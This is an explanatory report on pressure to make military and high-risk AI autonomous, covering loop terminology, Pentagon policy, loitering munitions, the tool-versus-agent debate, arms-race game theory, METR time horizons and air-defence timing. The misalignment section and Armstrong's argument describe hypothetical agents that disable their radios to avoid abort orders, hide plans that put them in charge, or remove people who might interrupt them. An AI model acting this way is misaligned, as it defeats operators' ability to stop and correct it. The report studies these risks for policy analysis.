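# Pressure to make military and other high-risk AI more autonomous, and the case for keeping humans in the loop

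## What it means to give AI agency or keep a human in the loop

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for tasks from sorting surveillance images to steering a missile through its last seconds of flight. Weapons policymakers have long debated how much of that work a machine may do without waiting for a person. A similar question arises in nuclear warning, cyber defence and stock trading, where a wrong action can do great harm before anyone reverses it. Officials, companies and campaigners speak loosely of agents and tools, loops, kill chains, human judgment and human control, so it helps to define these terms with a single example.

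Suppose an armed drone detects a truck and its software classifies it as a mobile air-defence radar. If the drone must send the picture to an operator and wait for approval before attacking, the operator is *in the loop*. If the drone starts its attack by itself while the operator watches a screen and has ten seconds to call it off, the operator is *on the loop*. If the drone attacks with nobody watching, or so far beyond radio range that nobody could stop it before the warhead goes off, the people who launched it are *out of the loop*.

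If the operator does nothing, a weapon with a person on the loop will strike, whereas one with a person in the loop will not. How useful a veto is depends on how long the operator has to use it. Ten seconds may be enough to look at a picture, but half a second is not, so an operator with only half a second is effectively out of the loop.

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, published nearly the same three definitions in 2012. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) cites them but argues that the Pentagon should drop the scheme, partly because a person's place in it depends on which process the loop describes. A driver using adaptive cruise control, which brakes and accelerates by itself, is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop, as a supervisor, if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with the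 uncrewed "wingman" aircraft that the US Air Force is developing, which would carry out a human pilot's orders on their own. Some would put that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

Industry adds to the confusion over these terms. In Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*, a representative of the defence company Anduril was asked how autonomous fighters would avoid attacking friendly aircraft, and promised a "human on the loop" who can make final decisions. If the aircraft must wait for those decisions, most people would say the human is in the loop. Speakers can clear up much of the confusion by naming the action, since a pilot can be in the loop for the missile launch and on the loop for the flying.

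### Tools, agents and degrees of agency

*Tool AI* informs or recommends and leaves every action to a person. In the valley, a tool would only mark the truck on a map. An *AI agent* chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. An agent told to clear the valley of radars would plan a search pattern, pick which vehicles to inspect, move closer to the doubtful ones, and perhaps attack.

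*Agency* is the degree to which a system chooses and executes its own steps. An Anduril representative told The War Zone that the company's small attack drone, the Bolt-M, was meant to leave the operator four simple decisions: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. Software handles much of the flying, so the drone already has more agency than one flown by hand. It would have more if the software also chose when to strike, and more still if it chose what to follow as well, leaving the operator to do little beyond pointing it at an area.

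An AI system can have a great deal of agency without controlling a weapon. Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that would plan, test and execute actions in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reports on one such tool. Software that analyses or recommends without firing anything is a *decision-support system*, but it can still be an agent if it gathers its own data and starts its own tasks. According to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg, a human operator initiates each action under current procedures, but the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisages AI launching some steps under a human supervisor.

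### The kill chain

A *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The US Air Force counts six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. That list grew out of a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, predicted that it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Others later added "engage" and "assess", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

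| Step | What happens | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors or informants detect a possible target | Scanning images and signals, flagging candidates |
| Fix | Analysts work out where it is | Computing coordinates, matching several sensors |
| Track | Someone keeps it in view | Following it as it moves |
| Target | A commander chooses it and picks a weapon | Ranking targets, proposing weapons |
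| Engage | The weapon attacks | Timing the shot, steering to impact |
| Assess | Analysts judge the effect | Comparing images from before and after |

The task in each row can be automated or left to a person independently of the others. Software can find and track potential targets while a person chooses the target, or a person can do everything up to the launch, after which the missile steers itself.

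A strike from the Iraq war shows where the time goes. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003 someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2:48 the US military re-routed a B-1 bomber, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater at the target, as Benitez (2017), in *It’s About Time*, tells it. Flying there and dropping the bombs took twelve minutes at most. The other forty-eight went on everything that came before, which is work that decision-support software could shorten without ever touching a weapon. (Saddam Hussein survived; American troops captured him that December.)

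American law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences but places no explicit limits on where in the targeting chain the military can use AI, ABC17 News reported in May 2026.

### The Pentagon's three categories

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target. The directive was first issued in 2012, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it.

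A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An *autonomous weapon system*, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* also selects and engages targets by itself, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. In the valley, the drone that waits is semi-autonomous, the drone with the ten-second veto is operator-supervised, and the drone that nobody can stop is autonomous with no supervision.

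Under the Pentagon's directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the ones selected, time the shot and home in on the target, provided the operator decides what to engage. "Fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch also qualify, as long as crews use them in ways that make it likely that the seeker will see only the chosen target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous and "on the loop" to operator-supervised, which works for most purposes. Fire-and-forget missiles fit less well, because the operator is in the loop when selecting the target but may have no way to call the missile back after launch, and so is out of the loop during its flight.

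What counts as selecting a target therefore matters a lot. An operator who picks out a "specific target group", meaning a discrete set such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, has selected a target. A general class or a type, such as one model of tank, does not qualify, so an operator who tells the weapon to attack any tank of that model has left the selection to the machine.

Even so, the boundary is unclear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive's definitions do not settle whether the drones may hunt them down one by one. The operator selected the formation, but it no longer exists, and something other than the operator now has to decide which tanks belonged to it.

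The three categories also apply only to weapon systems, and the directive excludes cyber capabilities and mines. Software that draws up a list of targets for a human to approve may shape a strike more than the missile's guidance does, but it is far from clear that any of the categories covers it.

### Judgment and control

Under the Pentagon's general standard, commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. The standard does not require a person to approve each strike. For example, a commander who studies a valley, concludes that the only radars in it belong to the enemy, and releases an autonomous drone there for one hour has exercised judgment over the use of force before the drone finds a target. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible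 because the right level of judgment depends on the setting.

*Meaningful human control*, the phrase that many states and campaigners prefer, sets a stricter standard than human judgment. A person may exercise judgment hours earlier and far away, whereas control also depends on what the weapon actually does. If a civilian convoy with a similar radio signature enters the valley after the launch, the commander's judgment may have been sound, but nobody has control over what happens next.

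It is hard to say how much stricter meaningful human control is, because there is no agreed threshold for "meaningful" either. British defence doctrine combines the two ideas, referring to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. DiNapoli goes further, arguing that the Pentagon already applies a standard of meaningful human control in a disjointed form and should adopt it openly for targeting. DiNapoli also argues that people can establish control at several stages, including while engineers are still developing the system. The gap between the two standards is fairly narrow if this counts as control, but wide if control has to be live at the moment of attack.

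### What a weapon can do and what its users let it do

Two loitering munitions show that autonomy is partly a matter of policy. A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and can circle for a long time before it strikes.

Anduril's Altius-600M is a tube-launched drone that can fly up to 280 miles or circle for up to four hours, according to OODA Loop. The United States has bought hundreds of them for Ukraine. With Anduril's software platform, Lattice, Altius drones can reportedly recognise and track targets, coordinate as a swarm and run a whole mission. The company has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a potential target, the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. If so, its users have been running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.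 Anduril is the main source for both the drones' capabilities and the operator's role, and Semafor noted that Reuters had found a gap between the company's claims and how some of its drones performed in tests and combat.

Israel's Harpy is a much older weapon, and its users delegate far more to it. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) unveiled it in the early 1990s, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Loitering Munitions* (2017). It homes in on the emissions of air-defence radars. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, describes it as a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies, attacks and destroys radars, and IAI advertises that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. An operator therefore need not have chosen the particular radar it hits. Just Security calls it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition,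 and it is hard to see how else to classify it, given the rule that a type of target is not a specific target group. The Harpy could work this way decades before modern AI because its task, finding working radars by the radio signals they emit, is so narrow.

In 2019 the same company introduced a smaller related weapon, the Mini Harpy. It also locks on to radar emissions, but operators keep control until the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage (Janes, 2019). The newer design restored human control, so weapons do not always become more autonomous from one design to the next.

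Outsiders can rarely tell from a weapon's hardware whether it was operating autonomously or under human control. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes.

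### What pushes the human out, and what the human is for

Six pressures recur wherever people consider giving a machine more freedom to act.

- **Speed.** General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators in 2020 that moving humans from in the loop to on it would allow decisions "at the speed of relevance".
- **Lost communications.** A drone that needs permission is useless once jamming cuts its radio link.
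- **Scale.** One operator cannot study every target that a swarm of hundreds finds.
- **Shortage of staff.** CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that decision-support AI could let headquarters do some planning faster and with less manpower.
- **Cost.** Pentagon officials setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command wrote in November 2026 of "winning the cost exchange", according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. In practice that means cheap drones destroying expensive weapons.
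- **Rivalry.** Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI.

The case for keeping a human in the loop rests on four things a person is supposed to contribute. The first is an understanding of context. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The second is a check on the machine's errors, although people are prone to *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. The third is restraint, which includes the legal duty to weigh the military gain against the harm to civilians and sometimes to hold fire. The fourth is accountability. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, gave permission to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun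 team all pointed to the enemy, and the shooting wounded two Rangers. Human judgment failed despite this evidence, but Ramos told the commander at once who had made the decision.

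## The proposal to build AI as a tool, and why competition works against it

The surest way to keep a person in the loop is to build AI that cannot act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute hoped to design an agent whose goals would make it safe to let it act freely. Karnofsky objected that nobody there had explained why advanced AI had to be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a reader's repost of the relevant part of the critique, proposes building a tool instead, modeled on Google Maps.

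Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would best serve a given goal, based on the available data. The tool then explains the result to its user, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculating from the doing in nearly all existing software, so they can choose which second step to write.

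An AI built as a tool is attractive because it does not pursue goals, so it has no reason to trick its user. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that is an ordinary mistake that someone may catch before anyone acts on it. People could also inspect the system's reasoning and find out what a goal would lead to before giving that goal to an agent.

Karnofsky expected the objection that someone would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals, and answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe goals. The remedy was therefore security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents. This works better against a rogue programmer than against a defence ministry, because the ministry is one of the bodies that would have to enforce the measures. Readers of the repost argued over whether anyone can hold off building agents for long. One compared agents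 to the atomic bomb. Another pointed out that nobody seems to have built a cobalt bomb, but conceded that such bombs need massive infrastructure and political will, whereas an agent may need only know-how once computers are fast enough.

An AI tool needs data, and gathering data is itself an action. Karnofsky suggested that the tool could explain what data it needed and why, and that developers could let it skip particular steps of human review once experience showed that those steps worked. This is sensible engineering, but it can also turn a tool into an agent. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began by picking out objects in drone video, later gained agency in much this way.

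### Why waiting is expensive

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, answered Karnofsky in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Branwen's economic argument starts from the fact that people seldom want information for its own sake. A driver wants to reach the destination without having to drive. An investor has little use for stock advice that is valid for only a few microseconds, and an army hunting Osama bin Laden gains little from learning where he was an hour ago.

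The next step in the argument is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the unchanged parts of a process limit how much speeding up the other parts can help. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only make the whole system twice as fast, while a rival system without the overseer doesn't have that limit.

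Branwen also argues that the human's contribution shrinks as the machine improves. The best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, the human mostly picked among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, and people's role had shrunk to preparing openings. The example is good evidence about tasks with fixed rules and a clear winner, but weaker evidence about a military strike, where the two sides may disagree about what counts as success and nobody counts the civilians an operator decided not to endanger.

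A simple formula shows how much approval costs. Suppose a job takes *n* steps, one after another. The machine needs *m* seconds for each, a person needs *h* seconds to review one, and people review a share *q* of them. The total time is then

*T* = *n*(*m* + *qh*).

If a task has 100 steps, and each step takes one second of machine time and one minute to review, then reviewing every step takes 100 × (1 + 60) = 6,100 seconds, or about an hour and forty minutes. Reviewing one step in ten takes 700 seconds, and reviewing none takes 100. The table shows what happens when a new chip halves the machine's time.

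| Share reviewed | Total at *m* = 1 second | Multiple of unreviewed time | Total at *m* = 0.5 seconds | Multiple of unreviewed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 6,100 s | 61 | 6,050 s | 121 |
| One in ten | 700 s | 7 | 650 s | 13 |
| None | 100 s | 1 | 50 s | 1 |

The new chip makes the unreviewed system twice as fast but saves the fully reviewed one less than one per cent of its time. Each approval still takes a minute, but a rival that skips reviews can now do about twice as much in that minute. So faster AI increases the pressure to drop reviews even if nobody's opinion of human judgment has changed.

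Hiring more reviewers helps only if the steps do not depend on each other. In that case, 60 reviewers could keep up with the slower machine, but the faster one would need 120. If step two depends on the outcome of step one, the extra reviewers have to wait.

A person can stay involved with less delay. An agent sent into the valley from the earlier example might take ninety-nine steps to search for, photograph and compare vehicles, and a hundredth to attack. If a person reviews only the attack, the job takes 160 seconds, a modest delay in exchange for a veto over the one step that nobody can undo. Reviewing only that step is the best practical answer to Branwen's speed argument, although the reviewer then depends on ninety-nine steps that no one checked.

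An organisation can also save time by shortening each review. Reviewing every step for six seconds takes 700 seconds in all, the same as reviewing a tenth of the steps for a minute each. The first policy keeps a human in the loop for every step, which sounds much better to the public, but six seconds may be too short for the reviewer to notice anything.

Human review is worthwhile when the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm caused by the delay. The expected harm prevented is the chance of an error, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times the damage it would do. Better AI makes errors rarer, which weakens the case for review, but a wrong strike can do so much damage that even a small chance of preventing one may justify a minute's delay.

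### Two rivals who would both prefer restraint

Speed matters most to a state when its rival is faster. Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to require human approval for strikes or let their weapons act alone. The numbers below are invented and only rank the outcomes for each state, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B requires approval | B goes autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires approval** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
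| **A goes autonomous** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by going autonomous whatever B does. It gets four instead of three if B requires approval, and two instead of one if B goes autonomous. B reasons the same way, so both end up with two, although both would have preferred the three they would have got if both had required approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It would explain how a government could sincerely want a human in the loop and still remove that human.

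The result depends on several assumptions. Autonomy must give a real military edge, and a side that holds back alone must end up worse off than if both sides adopt autonomy. Mutual autonomy must also be worse for both than mutual restraint, for instance because their speed advantages cancel out while the risk of accidents remains. The final assumptions are that neither side can see the other's choice in time to respond and that no one can enforce a promise.

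Verification can help sustain an agreement if the two states face the same choice year after year, because each can threaten to answer a breach by going autonomous for good. A state that breaks the agreement then gets a payoff of four in the first year and two in every later year, instead of three every year. Restraint holds if each state values next year at least half as much as this one. But if a breach stays hidden for five years, the state that broke the agreement gets four each year until then, and restraint holds only if each state values next year at least 87 per cent as much as this one. Slow detection is a serious problem for autonomous weapons because a software update may be enough to remove the approval step, and the hardware looks the same afterwards.

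Unreliable systems can remove the dilemma. Suppose a state that goes autonomous loses an average of 1.5 points because its weapons sometimes hit its own troops or the wrong target. Going autonomous alone is then worth 2.5 instead of 4, and going autonomous together is worth 0.5 instead of 2. Requiring human approval is now the better choice whatever the rival does, and neither side needs a treaty. But a government that underestimates the accident rate or ignores harm to civilians on the other side will act as if the original payoffs still applied.

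Accidents might instead come mainly from autonomous systems reacting to each other, as fast trading programs have done. If that makes the payoff from mutual autonomy zero for both states, a state facing an autonomous rival does better to hold back and accept a payoff of one. Each state then wants to go autonomous first and convince the other that it will not back down. This is the game of chicken, which rewards haste more than the prisoner's dilemma does.

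### Do agents also become more capable?

Branwen also argues that even someone who wants only good answers, and doesn't care about speed, will do better with an agent, because a system that can choose what to do can also choose how to learn.

The essay gives a short proof that the best agent does at least as well as the best tool, and better where action helps. An agent can always imitate a tool by only reporting its conclusions. Branwen adds that the agent must have had enough experience to learn when not to act. That experience is easy to get in chess or advertising. A weapon would have to get it in combat, or in simulations that may leave out the cases in which it should hold fire.

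The benefit of choice is clearest in the selection of data. Suppose a program has to learn the signal strength above which an emission comes from a radar. If it receives labelled examples at random, it needs roughly 1/*ε* of them to reach an error rate of *ε*, or about 1,000 for an error rate of one in a thousand. If it can choose its examples, it can request the label of a signal in the middle of the range, learn which half contains the threshold, and repeat the process on that half. The number of examples it needs then grows only with log(1/*ε*), and about ten are enough for the same error rate. Real problems are messier, but Branwen cites a 2010 survey by Settles for results of this kind.

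Choices of this sort occur throughout machine learning. A neural network can choose which parts of an image deserve more computation and how long to compute before answering. Training software can select the examples that the network gets wrong, or adjust how much the network changes after each mistake. Other programs search for better network designs. A system can also run experiments in the world and learn from the results. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned by predicting the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and reaching positions that had not occurred in human games.

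A system that learns only from a fixed set of human examples can also have dangerous gaps. Go programs trained that way responded badly to some terrible strategies, because no competent player had ever tried them and the data held no examples of how to counter them. An enemy will look for such gaps. A targeting tool that has seen only ordinary vehicles may fail when someone disguises one, and requiring a human operator to fire does little to help if the operator believes the tool.

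But the argument proves less than the essay's title suggests. Most of the choices on Branwen's list happen inside the computer. Nearly every modern language model computes which words to give more weight, for example, and nobody would call a translation program an agent for doing that. Developers can use all of these techniques and still require approval before the system moves a drone or contacts a server. A human veto limits what the system can learn only at the outermost level, where it learns by acting on the world. AlphaGo's experiments took place on a simulated board, and a cautious developer would want such experiments kept in simulation.

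Large language models complicate both sides' arguments. They gained most of their general knowledge by learning to predict text in fixed collections, which is how Karnofsky's camp might have hoped to build a tool. Yet Branwen noted how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could play the part of an agent with only this training.

### A tool that recommends becoming an agent

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in the blog post *Tools want to become agents* that a tool's own advice could be dangerous. Suppose someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and fast, so for almost any goal the best plan will involve putting the AI in charge of carrying it out. This need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a complicated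 scheme that puts the AI in charge along the way, or it might simply lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

Armstrong added that the tool might be motivated to hide this part of the plan, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it. One objection is that a tool is already an agent if it has preferences about what happens after it answers and is willing to deceive people to get its way. Karnofsky's tool has no such preferences, so Armstrong appears to assume what he set out to prove. One commenter similarly argued that a tool instructed to complete a finite task and stop has no reason to turn itself into an agent. Armstrong replied that even if the tool stops after suggesting a plan, the plan could still make it an agent.

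The objection rules out scheming, but an honest tool may still recommend removing human control. If a staff officer asks it for the fastest way to clear the valley of radars while the enemy is jamming the radio, the correct answer may well be to take the operator out of the loop. The approval formula gives the same answer, though it has no ambitions. The tool optimised what the officer asked for, which did not include a human veto because the officer forgot to request one. Armstrong conceded that it would take much more work to show how far the toy example applies to real systems.

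A tool also becomes harder to distinguish from an agent when people follow its advice every time, even if the software stays the same. Branwen points out that Google Maps, the original example of a tool, affects traffic because so many drivers follow its directions, and that Google surely adjusts it to attract more use. The drivers still steer, but the software has considerable influence over which streets fill up. A commander who accepts every target on a recommended list is in a similar position.

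### Designs that stop short of agency

Defenders of non-agentic AI have offered several replies since 2012. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, argued that general intelligence could emerge from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than from a single agent. One service translates, another designs circuits, and others develop new services. In this picture, the collection can do anything a general agent could, including speeding up AI research, without any part of it pursuing long-term goals in the world. Drexler also expected this approach to win commercially, which directly challenges Branwen's argument.

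Drexler was only partly right about how the industry would develop. Developers do give their systems bounded jobs with limits on time and computation. But a few general models now do the work of many specialised services, and companies sell them as agents.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more specific design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that produces theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, and both would account for their own uncertainty. If asked whether the truck in the valley is a radar, the system would give a probability and would not be trying to bring about any outcome. Bengio and colleagues proposed using it for scientific research and as a guardrail on other AI agents. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would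 estimate the chance that it would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that chance was too high.

This is a better answer to the speed problem than Karnofsky's, because the checker is also a machine. If each check took one second, the hundred-step job would take 200 seconds with every step reviewed, against 6,100 with a human reviewer. Faster chips would speed up the checking as well as the work, so checking would not take up a growing share of the total time, as human review does. But no human would have approved any of the steps. A machine may catch errors, but it cannot take responsibility for a strike, and it may miss the same errors as the agent if its developers trained it on similar data.

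In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow with the control they give up. They rank systems by how much control passes from people to software. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses among functions that programmers have written and, further up, decides which step to take and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without limits set in advance. They say developers should stop short of that level and keep people able to intervene. Developers could then have many of the benefits of agents without full autonomy, but this would not change the incentives of a state that believes its rival will build fully autonomous systems.

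### Misaligned agents with weapons

An AI agent is *misaligned* if it pursues goals other than the ones its developers meant to give it. This can happen because developers usually shape an agent's goals indirectly, by rewarding certain results in training, and the agent may learn to get the reward in a way they didn't intend. Branwen quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined software whose plan for an innocent task starts with acquiring more computing power and eliminating the people who might interrupt it. The warning also applies to tools, since a powerful enough tool may have to plan this way internally to find good answers.

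The problem is worse in weapons and infrastructure. A misaligned agent that writes office software would have to gain control of a dangerous system before it could do large-scale physical harm, but one that runs a drone fleet or a power grid already controls one. Military engineers also design their systems to be difficult to jam, deceive or shut down. If such a system is misaligned, those protections make it harder for its owners to stop it. An agent that loses points whenever its operators abort a mission might learn to turn off its radio so that it can't receive the order.

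The usual reply is that most military autonomy is nothing like this. The Harpy, for example, homes in on radio emissions. It has no representation of its operators, so it cannot plan how to deal with them or decide to deceive them. It can hit the wrong emitter, but the remedy is testing and careful use, since the weapon has no hidden goals. The reply seems right for such weapons, and talk of AI takeovers distracts from how they actually kill the wrong people.

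The misalignment argument applies to the general-purpose models that armed forces have begun to use for planning and targeting, even when those models control no weapon directly. They can form a representation of their operators, write code and pursue a goal over many steps. Human approval of each strike would help, but a person who sees only the final recommendation cannot check whether the agent spent the previous hour working towards a different goal.

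### How far commercial AI had moved by late 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it was close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, since it answered questions and left any action to the user. Turning such a model into an agent took little extra software. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, routinely does this with a "scaffold", a program that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop so that it can act, see the result and act again. Karnofsky was right that developers can separate calculation from execution, but that separation also makes it easy to add execution back.

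METR measures how well the resulting agents work by their *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the testers first estimate how long a skilled human takes to do each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then fit a curve to each agent's results that shows how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. An agent with a horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself usually works several times faster.

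In March 2025, the longest tasks that AI models could complete were ones that take a person about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

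The trend is more certain than any individual time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were systematically wrong. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, so some of the early growth in horizons required less improvement in AI than the growth from half an hour upwards.

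Real work is less tidy than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason not to treat the chart as a forecast of what agents will do in an office or a headquarters, where instructions are vague and much of the relevant knowledge is in people's heads.

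Judgment has also improved more slowly than coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best recent models come close to METR's standard for test design, though, while those of a year earlier fell clearly short. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, which is possible in mathematics and programming but not for a commander's decision to hold fire.

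A 50 per cent success rate would be far too low for a weapon, and METR does not publish a horizon for 99 per cent because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If operators could tell these tasks apart beforehand, they would know which ones to give to a human reviewer.

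## Air and missile defence: Patriot and Aegis

Air defence was the first kind of combat in which armed forces accepted weapons that fire by themselves. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) traces this development in the United States to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and the fear of atomic bombers that followed. In the late 1950s a computer network called SAGE began turning radar reports into tracks of approaching aircraft and showing operators which defences could reach them, but the operators still gave the orders. By the 1980s the US Army had Patriot, a land-based missile system, and the Navy had Aegis, which connects a warship's radar to its weapons. Both could detect a target and launch a missile without waiting for a person. Phalanx, a gun used as a warship's last line of defence, can also fire without waiting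 for a person (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Hands on the Trigger*, 2026).

Commanders accepted this partly because the task is narrow. A computer can recognise a fast object heading for a ship more easily than a combatant in a crowd. Defenders also risk more by waiting, because a ship's crew may die, whereas an attacker who hesitates may miss an opportunity. The Pentagon's 2023 directive exempted some supervised defensive weapons from the senior review it required for other autonomous weapons.

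### How many seconds are left for a person

The curve of the Earth prevents a ship's radar 16 metres above the water from detecting a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 25 kilometres away. From there, the missile reaches the ship in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 28 seconds at 900 metres a second.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because their interceptor has to reach the missile while it is still well away from the ship, say, 5 kilometres. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives the timing of two missiles that the cruiser Vincennes fired. They left the ship 17 seconds after the captain turned the firing key and took 21 seconds to cover eight nautical miles, an average of about 700 metres a second. The table uses those numbers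 and assumes ten seconds for the radar to confirm the track and the computer to classify it.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it is 5 km away | 67 s | 22 s |
| Detection and classification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −7 s | −7 s |
| Left for deciding and launching | 50 s | 5 s |
| Left for deciding if launch takes 17 s | 33 s | None (12 s too late) |

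Thirty-three seconds is enough to read a console and question a colleague, but against the faster missile a person has five seconds at best. If several missiles arrived together, the crew would have to divide that time among them. Better sensors can recover some of the lost time. If an aircraft spotted the fast missile at 50 kilometres and passed on the track, the crew would gain another 28 seconds.

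### What the crew can stop

Aegis has four settings for firing and Patriot has two.

| Mode | What the computer does | What a person must do | Person's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis manual | Displays the track | Prepare the shot and fire | In the loop |
| Aegis Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decide and fire | In the loop |
| Aegis Auto SM | Prepares more of it | Take a positive step to fire | In the loop |
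| Aegis Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Nothing, but can stop it | On the loop |
| Patriot semi-automatic | Classifies the track and supports the engagement | Authorise the engagement | In the loop |
| Patriot automatic | Fires at threats that meet set criteria | Nothing, but can stop it | On the loop |

Crews of both systems can also abort a missile in flight if they realise their mistake in time. They never see the target itself. A Patriot operator sees a symbol that depends on how the computer has classified the track. Officers aboard the Vincennes saw symbols on large screens, labelled with course and speed, but had to look at a smaller console for altitude.

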